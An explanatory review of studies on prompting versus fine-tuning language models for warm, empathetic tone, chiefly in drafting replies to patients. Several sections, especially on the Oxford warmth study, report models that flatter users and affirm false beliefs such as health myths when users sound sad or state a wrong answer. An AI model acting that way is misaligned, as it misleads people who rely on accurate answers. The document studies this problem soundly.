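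Despite these results, Liu and colleagues see a strong case for a model that the hospital runs itself. When they wrote, US hospitals could lawfully use OpenAI's models on identifiable patient messages only by working with Microsoft and Epic, the company behind many hospitals' record systems. Any hospital could adapt a public model on its own computers, without sending patients' messages elsewhere. This argument supports running a model locally but not necessarily fine-tuning it, since a hospital can also use a local model with a prompt alone.

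### Engineering a prompt inside the record system

*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to improve draft replies to patients without training the model. At UW Health in Wisconsin, GPT-4 was already drafting replies inside Epic for 27 physicians, using a prompt that the hospital's specialists had written. At the end of August 2023, the team replaced that prompt with an engineered one.

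They began with a plain instruction from the specialists and had ChatGPT paraphrase it 20 times. They then ranked the paraphrases by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The usual formula for a text of N words is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(next word | text so far) )

Text that the model can easily predict has low perplexity. Earlier research had linked low-perplexity prompts with better results, so the team kept the five prompts with the lowest scores. The published scores for these prompts range from 0.0037 to 0.0043, but the perplexity formula can't give a value below 1, so the team must have used a different scale.

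The team next added three to five examples, invented by the specialists, of the kind of reply they wanted. They then used each of the five prompts to generate five replies. Another language model converted these 25 replies, and reference replies written by specialists, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The team chose the prompt whose replies were closest on average to the references, and attached details from the patient's record, such as medicines and test results.

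All five finalist prompts asked for a helpful, honest reply with a positive tone and a formal greeting. None mentioned empathy, so the study tested prompting for better drafts in general.

Physicians gave a thumbs-down to 12.0% of drafts with the old prompt and 8.2% with the new one, but the share of drafts they used fell from about 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues suspect that the physicians had already made up their minds about the tool and stopped paying attention to it. Use rose to 35.8% after the study period, when 17 nurses joined and staff received more training, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. No comparison group kept the old prompt, and the team collected no data on patients' experience.

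### Tone and time in everyday use

Most hospitals that have tried AI drafts report similarly low use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. Refining the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%. Clinicians at a Dutch hospital used drafts much more often, in 58% of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025).

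Staff mention tone more consistently than any other benefit. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a US trial in which more than 90% of nurses believed the drafts improved empathy and tone. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024) reports that physicians at UC San Diego valued AI drafts as a compassionate starting point, though some found the tone too nice. In the examples from the UC San Diego trial, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

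In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), sixteen physicians rated AI drafts as more empathetic than human replies. But the drafts were longer and harder to read, which may cancel out the benefit for some patients. In the New York study, physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A single hospital-wide prompt, the only kind UW Health could use, is unlikely to suit both groups.

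The evidence on time is less encouraging. The UC San Diego study compared 52 physicians who received drafts with 70 others. Those with drafts spent longer reading messages, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. Dutch clinicians wrote faster when they kept part of a draft, but reading took up the time they saved. Staff in New York answered 6.76% sooner. However, the system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no answer, which gave staff more to review.

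Drafted replies may make answering patients feel easier. In a Stanford trial covered by Hu, Guo and colleagues, clinicians' scores for task load and exhaustion fell significantly, although the time they spent on messages did not change.

### Errors in drafts

The same review includes a test of GPT-4 on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. In another test, urologists considered only 47% of GPT-3.5's replies to real patients acceptable, though they judged the risk of harm minimal. Both models are now old. Most of the live trials measured use, opinions and time, so they reveal little about how often a harmful draft gets past a busy clinician. One way to reduce this risk is to have the model edit a reply the physician has already written.

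### Fine-tuning and prompting compared at Dartmouth

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning and prompting on a larger scale. At Dartmouth, the researchers adapted three models of about 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, using 144,000 real portal conversations. They tried a plain prompt, a prompt describing eight themes of a good reply (such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans in case the patient gets worse), and supervised fine-tuning. In some versions, they followed fine-tuning with DPO on 8,000 pairs in which another model had added these themes to a reply or removed them.

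To estimate how much editing a draft would need, they compared it with a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The final score combines them:

edit-F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The small models averaged 0.16 with the plain prompt, 0.15 with the themed prompt, 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.20 after DPO on 100 partly synthetic messages. The best small model, a Qwen3 trained with DPO, scored 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 with the themed prompt, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 with the plain one. A hospital could therefore get similar results from a small model on its own computers, which strengthens Liu and colleagues' case for local models.

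None of these scores looks high, but even one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when treated as a draft of another clinician's. The measure can't show whether drafts save time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the team has not yet measured how long doctors spend editing.

The content of the drafts is more revealing. The table gives the share of replies that contained each theme, averaged over the three small models and three sets of messages:

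| Source of reply | Empathy | Questions about symptoms | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 85% | 36% | 34% |
| Plain prompt | 94% | 2% | 89% |
| Themed prompt | 95% | 26% | 94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 2% | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 99% | 29% | 28% |

With a plain prompt, the models expressed empathy but almost never asked about symptoms, and went straight to explaining what might be wrong. Supervised fine-tuning stopped them from going straight to an explanation, but they still rarely asked about symptoms, probably because the replies they were trained on rarely did either. Clinicians had written those replies in a hurry, as they had the replies used to train CLAIR-Short, and only 5% of the replies sent through the portal asked about symptoms. When the team paid clinicians to write ideal replies, using a form that prompted them for each theme,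 the share was 23% in one set of messages and 79% in another.

The questions an AI draft fails to ask can matter more than its tone. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

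## A voice assistant fine-tuned on 100 examples

In the Dartmouth comparison, fine-tuning was only slightly better than a prompt. The strongest direct case for fine-tuning comes from outside medicine. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained small models to answer questions in a natural, conversational tone, so that software could read the replies aloud. They report that training on as few as 100 examples worked better than a detailed prompt. Marquardt and Brule both work for Restack, which sponsored the research and offers software for running custom models.

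Their main model was the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the same very small model Tsai and Chen used. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and two commercial models from OpenAI, GPT-4o mini (2024) and GPT-4.1 mini (2025).

### Training answers made from Wikipedia

Marquardt and Brule wanted the models to learn a style without learning a subject, so they drew sections at random from English Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a question and an answer from each section, then rephrased the answer in a conversational tone without changing its content. In one published example, the rephrased answer about a closed swimming pool begins, "Well, the pool closed down in 1967".

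A program then gave each rephrased answer a Flesch reading-ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. If an answer scored below 75, Gemini simplified it again, up to three times, and the program discarded any answer that still failed. It also rejected questions that closely resembled earlier ones. This process produced 10,000 pairs of questions and answers without human writers. Marquardt and Brule kept 1,000 pairs for testing and made training sets of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 from the rest.

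### Results with 100 examples and with thousands

A reply counted as conversational if it scored at least 60. The original models received a prompt asking for a natural, spoken tone, one to four sentences and a reading-ease score above 60. Only 23% of Llama's replies passed, 29% of GPT-4o mini's and 46% of GPT-4.1 mini's. After training on 9,000 examples, the best Llama version and both OpenAI models passed on 97% to 98% of replies.

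With 100 examples, only six of the 23 configurations in the paper's appendix passed 90%, although a figure caption in the paper puts most configurations above that level. The other 17 scored between 23% and 78%. With 1,000 examples, 16 of the 23 passed 90%.

The table shows how much the results depended on the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. "8-bit" and "16-bit" refer to how precisely the computer stored the original model's weights during training. The ranges for Llama cover three LoRA ranks (32, 48 and 64).

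| Model and settings | No training | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 1B, 8-bit, highest learning rate | 22–23% | 92–95% | 97% | 97–98% |
| Llama 1B, 8-bit, lowest learning rate | 22% | 23–32% | 91–93% | 96–97% |
| Llama 1B, 16-bit, highest learning rate | 33% | 47–51% | 87–93% | 96–98% |
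| Llama 1B, 16-bit, lowest learning rate | 33% | 36–37% | 41–43% | 46–51% |

The training used 32 examples per update and went through the data five times, so 100 examples changed Llama's weights at most about 20 times. The learning rate was also low, so the model barely changed. The advantage of 8-bit storage is harder to explain, because it is the less precise format. Marquardt and Brule suggest that the rounding errors acted as helpful noise, but they didn't test this.

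A hundred examples can therefore be enough to change a model's tone, with the right settings. Finding those settings was easy here because a program can score thousands of replies for reading ease at almost no cost. A developer training for empathy would need people or a model judge to compare the replies each setting produces.

### What the prompt left out

The comparison put prompting at an unnecessary disadvantage. The prompt described the reading-ease score but didn't explain how to raise it, for instance by using short words. The target score in the prompt was also just above the pass mark, while every training answer had scored at least 75. Marquardt and Brule argue that sample replies in a prompt can bias a model towards accidental features of the samples, and that long prompts are slower and cost more to run, but they did not test a prompt with samples.

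Prompting can also produce this style, as the training data shows. Gemini wrote all 10,000 simplified answers in response to prompts. A program checked each answer, and Gemini had up to three more attempts if an answer failed. A live assistant could use the same process, although the retries would delay some replies.

An earlier study, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), had more success with instructions alone. Its prompt, based on advice for radio journalists, asked for simple vocabulary and sentences, no jargon, no bullet points, and only the first few steps of a long answer. GPT-4's mean reading ease rose from 52.5 to 75.1, and its replies shrank from 182 words to 37. The same prompt raised the score of Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 49.7 to 68.9, but OLMo, a model of similar size, improved only from 51.1 to 53.6. Some small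 models evidently respond much less to such instructions, so the result for Llama 1B may not apply to larger models.

Cho and colleagues also trained Falcon and OLMo on the preferences of people who had listened to pairs of replies. Listeners liked the replies best when the model had both this training and a prompt with sample replies. But they preferred GPT-4 with a prompt to the best of the trained Falcon models.

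### Reading ease and tone

A prompted reply could fail the reading-ease test without being hard to follow. The prompted GPT-4o mini answered a question about the advantage of a CI/CD pipeline, which tests and releases software automatically, in three short sentences, including "This leads to faster development, fewer bugs, and quicker feedback." That reply scored 34. The fine-tuned model's reply, which included the phrase "just automates the boring stuff", scored 75. It sounds more like speech, but Marquardt and Brule did not ask listeners to judge whether it was better.

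Cho and colleagues did ask listeners, and found that reading ease only partly explained their choices. The version of OLMo that listeners liked best scored 51.6 for reading ease, barely above the original.

Reading ease is an even worse guide to empathy. The sentence "You have cancer" scores 91. A kinder version, "I'm sorry to have to tell you that the biopsy unfortunately shows cancer," scores 57 and would fail the test. Medical replies also need some long words, such as "antibiotic" and "chemotherapy", which lower the score whatever the tone.

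### Checking facts by embedding similarity

Marquardt and Brule wanted to know whether training had damaged the content of the replies. Like the UW Health team, they used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, known as an embedding model, to compare each reply with the expected answer. If a and b are the two lists, the similarity is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Texts with closely related meanings score near 1. The best Llama model's average rose from 0.79 to 0.85 with training, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.85 to 0.87. Marquardt and Brule conclude that the replies had not got worse. However, the expected answers shared the training answers' conversational style, so some of the increase may reflect style.

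This check would catch nonsense or off-topic answers, but it can easily miss a false statement. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) attributes this to the training of embedding models, which places texts with related wording and topics close together whether or not they are true. "Sydney" should therefore look almost as good as "Canberra" as an answer to a question about Australia's capital. Marín treats this explanation as a working hypothesis because no one has proved it for embedding models in general.

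Embedding models are particularly weak at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the model must also work out which one fits. But in a separate test, sentences that were identical except for neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1. Deng and colleagues warn that models could confuse blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 in the same way.

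In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether embeddings could detect plausible false answers written by ChatGPT. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of the false answers, the method also flagged every correct one. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught just 67% of the false ones. Embeddings set to catch the same share would still have flagged about 78% of the correct answers. A model judge is therefore a better check, but it can miss a third of the errors.

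A stricter check would be useful because the model learned from questions and answers without the Wikipedia sections behind them. A 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to already contain the reason a particular swimming pool closed in 1967, so training on that answer may make it more likely to invent dates and reasons. In a medical assistant, the same problem could produce a friendly reply with an invented dose.

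### Six emotions in GPT-3.5

In a study at the German Aerospace Center, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. For *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, they asked GPT-3.5 to answer 80 questions while expressing anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Half the questions were factual and half called for more personal answers. Each prompt produced 480 replies, one for every combination of question and emotion.

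A classifier, a small model trained to recognise emotions, labelled each reply. The emotion score measures how well these labels matched the requested emotions, with 1 as a perfect match. Sahler and Jentzsch tried more than 20 prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on 96 examples written by people. The table shows the best version of each approach:

| Approach | Emotion score | Correct factual answers | Variety of word pairs | Reading ease |
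|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion requested | – | 100% | 0.97 | 62 |
| Instruction only | 0.74 | 97.5% | 0.98 | 74 |
| Instruction to explain the emotion step by step | 0.53 | 97.5% | 0.90 | 69 |
| Six sample replies | 0.79 | 97.5% | 0.97 | 73 |
| Six sample replies with explanations | 0.70 | 97.9% | 0.98 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned on 96 examples | 0.74 | 90.4% | 0.78 | 88 |

The fine-tuned model expressed the emotions about as well as the model prompted with a plain instruction, but its answers were worse. It repeated itself, as in "It can get infected, it can get burned, it can get cut", and could not correctly name the world's longest river. The prompted model also lost some accuracy, mostly because it acted out the emotion instead of answering. One reply included "a bit sad because I don't know the chemical formula for table salt".

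The fine-tuned model had a reading ease of 88, so it would have ranked well above the others by the measure that Marquardt and Brule used for tone. Sahler and Jentzsch also compared the replies with the neutral answers using BERTScore, which matches embeddings of individual words. This would not have exposed the fine-tuned model's errors either, because it scored 0.867, slightly above the 0.861 for the approach that gave the most correct answers, sample replies with explanations.

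The six sample replies' lead on emotion is less certain. Sahler and Jentzsch chose the best prompt using the same questions they then used to score it, which favours prompting, and no people rated the emotions. The result also depended heavily on the samples. Six replies by one person gave the winning score of 0.79, while six by another person, answering a different question, gave 0.65. Samples written by a language model gave 0.61, and when they contained emojis and hashtags, GPT-3.5 copied them. This supports Marquardt and Brule's concern about accidental features of the samples.

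### Why the two studies disagree

The studies found that about 100 examples can noticeably change how a model writes. Their results on prompting differ, partly because they tested different instructions. GPT-3.5 could already write with "joy" or "disgust" when asked, so fine-tuning could add little. A reading-ease score above 60 is a much less familiar instruction, and the prompted models usually missed it. Prompting for empathy is more like prompting for joy or disgust, since the original models in the earlier medical studies often became more empathetic when prompted to.

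The training examples also differed. Marquardt and Brule used 100 answers in one style, all written by one model and filtered by one rule. Sahler and Jentzsch used 96 examples written by six people and divided among six emotions, about 16 each. They suspect that too little variety in the data caused the repetition. The drop in correct answers may instead have appeared because Sahler and Jentzsch checked the facts directly. Marquardt and Brule's models might also have lost accuracy, but their similarity scores could not show it.

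Sample replies in a prompt carry a risk in medicine because the model can copy details that don't apply to the patient. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B turn technical cancer reports into letters that patients could understand. Adding an expert's sample text for each section made the letters slightly easier to read and raised their similarity to expert letters (BERTScore) from 0.53 to 0.63. But oncologists found errors that could harm a patient in 10 of 25 letters, compared with 5 of 25 without the samples. The increase was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but some of the errors clearly occurred because the model copied a drug from the sample and recommended it to a patient who should not have received it.

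## The Oxford experiment on training models to be warm

Sahler and Jentzsch tested only one model, on 40 factual questions. In April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature* of whether training for tone reduces accuracy. They trained five models to be warmer, compared each with its original on questions with known answers, and analysed almost 440,000 replies. On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When three of the models received the same warmth instructions in a system prompt instead, the losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent.

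### Rewriting real chats in a friend's voice

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues removed unsuitable material with an automatic filter, then used simple word patterns to sort the rest into six types: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else. They sampled equally from all six because a model trained mostly on one type might become warm only in that type of conversation, and a model trained without refusals might lose the ability to refuse. The final set had 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies, and the selection did not favour medical conversations.

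GPT-4o then rewrote every reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) give the full instructions in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They asked GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" by showing empathy for the user's situation, validating their feelings, reassuring them, and using "we" and contractions. GPT-4o also had to keep every factual detail, add very little length, and leave code, equations and quotations unchanged.

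The study tests a stronger and more informal kind of warmth than most medical developers would aim for, since few clinics would want a doctor to write like a patient's best friend. A milder tone might reduce accuracy less.

### Training the five models

The five models, all from 2024, were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (Llama-8B and Llama-70B), Mistral-Small, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 (Qwen-32B) and GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the first four using LoRA, with the rank set to 8 and alpha to 16. LoRA multiplies its correction by alpha divided by the rank, so these settings doubled it.

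The learning rate was 0.00001, each update used 16 examples, and dropout was 0.1, all of which are common settings. Dropout switched off a random tenth of the correction's inputs at each step, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. The training ran on two H100 graphics processors, or three for Llama-70B.

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so Ibrahim and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts all the weights. Customers can't see the service's learning rate and can only scale it by a multiplier. The team tried several multipliers and chose 0.25, which made GPT-4o become warmer at about the same pace as the other models.

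The team trained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 1,500 prompts that were not in the training data, and the team measured the warmth of the answers with SocioT, the word-likelihood score described earlier. Warmth rose steeply over the first two epochs and then levelled off, so Ibrahim and colleagues used the copies from epoch 2, which had received a few hundred updates at most.

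The researchers compared accuracy only between the original models and these copies, so the results don't show whether half an epoch of training would have added some warmth with a smaller loss of accuracy. A developer who saves copies during training could measure the warmth and accuracy of each one.

### The rise in errors

Each model answered questions from four tests. One of them, MedQA, normally presents a medical exam case with a list of possible answers. To make it more like a real chat, Ibrahim and colleagues changed openings such as "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old", and let the models answer in their own words. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong, averaged over the five models.

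| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories and false news | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 points |

GPT-4o judged the replies by comparing each one with a correct and an incorrect answer. The marking was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if any part of it matched the correct answer. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235 replies. They agreed with GPT-4o on 90.2% and 86.0% of them, and with each other on 95.7%. GPT-4o had also written the warm training replies and was one of the models tested. If it favours text in its own style, that should have helped the warm models.

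The four rises average 6.8 points. To allow for differences between tests and models, Ibrahim and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression:

log [ P(wrong) ÷ P(right) ] = constant + 0.4266 × warm + test + model

"Warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one, and the last two terms adjust for the difficulty of the test and the ability of the model. A coefficient of 0.4266 multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53. This would raise an error rate of 20% to about 28%, and one of 4% to 6%. The average increase over all the questions is 7.43 percentage points.

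The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Relative to those rates, errors rose by an average of 60.3% across the tests. This relative increase was largest where the original models rarely made errors, as on disinformation.

### A medical question before and after training

Ibrahim and colleagues' web page about the study gives the example of someone asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. They write that most models confirm this is a hoax, but a warm model might reply that coughing is "an interesting response" to a heart attack and that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

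The judge would compare both replies with the correct answer, that coughing does not work. The ordinary reply matches it. The warm reply supports the myth without correcting it, so it would count as wrong even under the lenient rule. A person with chest pain who believed the myth might delay calling an ambulance.

The warm reply offers neither the correct information nor any sympathy or comfort. A kind and accurate reply is easy to write: "That must be a frightening thought. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, so please call an ambulance at the first sign of one."

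The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) prints two replies about the Apollo moon landings. The original model confirms that the landings were real. The warm model replies that there are "lots of differing opinions" and that some people have doubts. This reply states nothing false, but it treats a settled question as open. A patient who asked whether a vaccine causes autism could receive the same kind of reply.

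### Sad users and false beliefs

Patients rarely phrase their questions as an exam would, and may mention that they have had a terrible week or that they already suspect a cause. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of such remarks by adding short statements to the same questions. Some expressed sadness, anger or happiness. Others expressed closeness to the model, admiration for it or superiority over it, and the rest made the question sound important or trivial.

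Emotional statements widened the average gap between the warm and original models from 7.43 to 8.87 points. The gap was largest when users expressed sadness, at 11.9 points, and narrowed to 5.24 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

To test for sycophancy, the team also had the user state a wrong answer. In the coughing example, the user might add that they had told some friends it works. Every model made more errors when the user did this, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

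Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap, because the warm models were already less accurate than the originals when the user stated no belief. In the regression in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, the gap was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the belief added about 3.4 points. The preprint also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm incorrect beliefs. This is the same result in relative terms, since the original models got roughly a quarter of these questions wrong and 11 points is a little over 40% of that.

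The averages also hide large differences between the models. The preprint gives the gap for each one, in percentage points:

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

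When the user sounded sad, the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions grew much wider for Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but narrowed for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. Llama-8B is the most worrying case for a developer, because a test with ordinary exam questions would not have revealed the problem. On plain questions, its warm version was almost as accurate as the original, at about 70%. When the user sounded sad, the original stayed at 71% and the warm version fell to 58%.

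Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if few real messages combine personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question. Messages to a doctor could easily combine all three, since a worried patient often has both a question and a theory about the answer. However, the statements added in the tests were short and unrelated to the question, so a model might respond differently to a patient who is sad because of the diagnosis they are asking about.

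### The headline range of 10 to 30 points

The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. That range is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points, and the average increase was below 10 points on each of the four tests.

The preprint breaks the results down by five models and 18 kinds of message, from a plain question to one with both a personal statement and a false belief. Averaged over the four tests, the gaps in these 90 combinations run from 0.25 to 27.5 points. About a third are 10 points or more, and nearly all of those are from Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's gap reaches 10 points. This suggests that the headline range describes the worst combinations of model and message rather than the usual effect of warmth training.

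Some of the publicity made the effect sound even larger. Rocher and colleagues' press release says warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", confusing percentages with percentage points. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 72.6% correct loses 7.4 percentage points, or about 9% of its accuracy. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, describes 10 to 30 points as the overall increase in errors, although the article also lists the four smaller averages.

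### Testing other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had lost general ability, become less likely to refuse requests, or started giving shorter replies. They also trained three of the models to be cold.

The researchers tested general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models scored about the same as the originals, apart from Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also lost 2.1 points on MMLU, a small drop but larger than the margins of error.

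The losses on these tests don't match the losses in conversation. Mistral-Small scored 70.5% on MMLU before and after training, yet its accuracy on plain conversational questions fell the most. Llama-8B lost the most on MMLU but almost nothing on the plain questions. Warmth training evidently did not erase much knowledge. A warm model may still pick the right answer from a list but fail to give it in a friendly reply, so standard tests can miss a loss of accuracy in a medical assistant's conversations.

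The team tested refusals with AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. The warm and original models refused at similar rates. Mistral-Small refused only about half of the requests in either version.

On ordinary medical questions, by contrast, the warm Llama models declined far less often than the originals. The original Llama-70B declined to answer, or used a phrase such as "I cannot" or "as an AI", in 633 of roughly 14,000 replies to MedQA questions, and its warm version did so in 50. For Llama-8B the number fell from 708 to 56. Ibrahim and colleagues left these replies out of the error rates, so the warm Llama models may have been scored on more of the difficult questions. This could explain a small part of their losses on MedQA, but not the losses of GPT-4o or Mistral-Small, which seldom declined medical questions before or after training. The drop also matters to patients, whether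 or not the models' answers are right.

Reply length also explained little of the increase in errors. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and longer replies were slightly more accurate, perhaps because they were more likely to include the correct answer. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for only about half a point. After adjusting for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

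### Training on cold rewrites

In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations. GPT-4o rewrote the replies to be concise, direct and free of empathy, and was again instructed to keep the facts. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

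The cold models mostly did not become less accurate. Depending on the model and the type of message, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original model's to 13 points below. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o changed little, and Llama-70B improved. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

This is good evidence that the style of the training replies mattered, but it has gaps. The smaller models, Llama-8B and Mistral-Small, received no cold training, and Mistral-Small had lost the most accuracy on plain questions. GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version, so cold training may have changed it less. The cold replies were more direct as well as less kind, and learning to answer directly could have offset some damage from the training itself. A third version, trained on ChatGPT's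 unaltered replies, would have helped separate these effects, and Shi and colleagues report that such training also lowers scores.

### The same instructions in a system prompt

The last experiment in the Oxford study compares training with prompting. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o the warmth instructions used in the rewriting as a system prompt, then asked them the same questions.

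Accuracy fell in some cases, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tests. The largest losses came when the user stated a false belief, at up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. The preprint has detailed results for these two models. The table shows the change from the original model in the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four tests:

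| Model and message | Warm fine-tuning | Warm system prompt | Cold fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, question alone | −4.8 | +4.4 | +7.1 |
| Llama-70B, sadness | −11.5 | +2.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama-70B, false belief | −4.5 | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Llama-70B, both | −10.2 | −3.7 | +4.2 |
| Qwen-32B, question alone | −9.7 | −4.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-32B, sadness | −20.8 | −5.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-32B, false belief | −13.2 | −9.3 | +0.1 |
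| Qwen-32B, both | −27.5 | −10.3 | −0.2 |

With the prompt, Llama-70B became more accurate on plain questions and on questions from sad users. It lost accuracy on only a few types of message, all containing a false belief, and the average loss for each type was at most 3.7 points. Qwen-32B lost accuracy on every type, by up to 11.8 points. The higher figures of 14 and 12 points probably come from single tests rather than averages.

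For both models, the prompt was clearly safer than fine-tuning. The advantage was greatest when the user was sad. In that case, Qwen-32B lost 5.1 points with the prompt and 20.8 after training. The advantage was smaller when the user stated a false belief, and Qwen-32B's loss with the prompt was about 70% of its loss after training. Prompting therefore doesn't remove the risk of sycophancy, and a developer would need to test the particular model.

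The comparison covers only accuracy, but a fair choice between prompting and training also depends on how warm the replies were. A prompt that produced less warmth than the training would be expected to do less harm. The prompt also told the models only to change their style, whereas GPT-4o was told to preserve all the facts when it rewrote existing replies. Explicitly telling the prompted models to put accuracy first might have reduced the losses.

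Other tests of prompts have also found large differences between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. An agreeable persona made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B notably more sycophantic, but had much less effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. The paper recommends adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy".

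A prompt can encourage agreement without mentioning tone. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models at Meta with messages that invited them to endorse doubtful claims. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Hospitals often add details from the patient's record to a prompt, as UW Health did, and might see a similar effect, although the study's profiles described invented people and not medical histories.

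### Why factual rewrites trained a less accurate model

Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to change the style of the training replies but not the facts, yet the models trained on the rewrites became less accurate. The simplest explanation would be that GPT-4o introduced factual errors. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 rewrites by hand, 1.4% of the total, and do not report how many contained errors. Even if all 50 were accurate, as many as 6% of the rewrites, or about 220 replies, could plausibly have contained mistakes.

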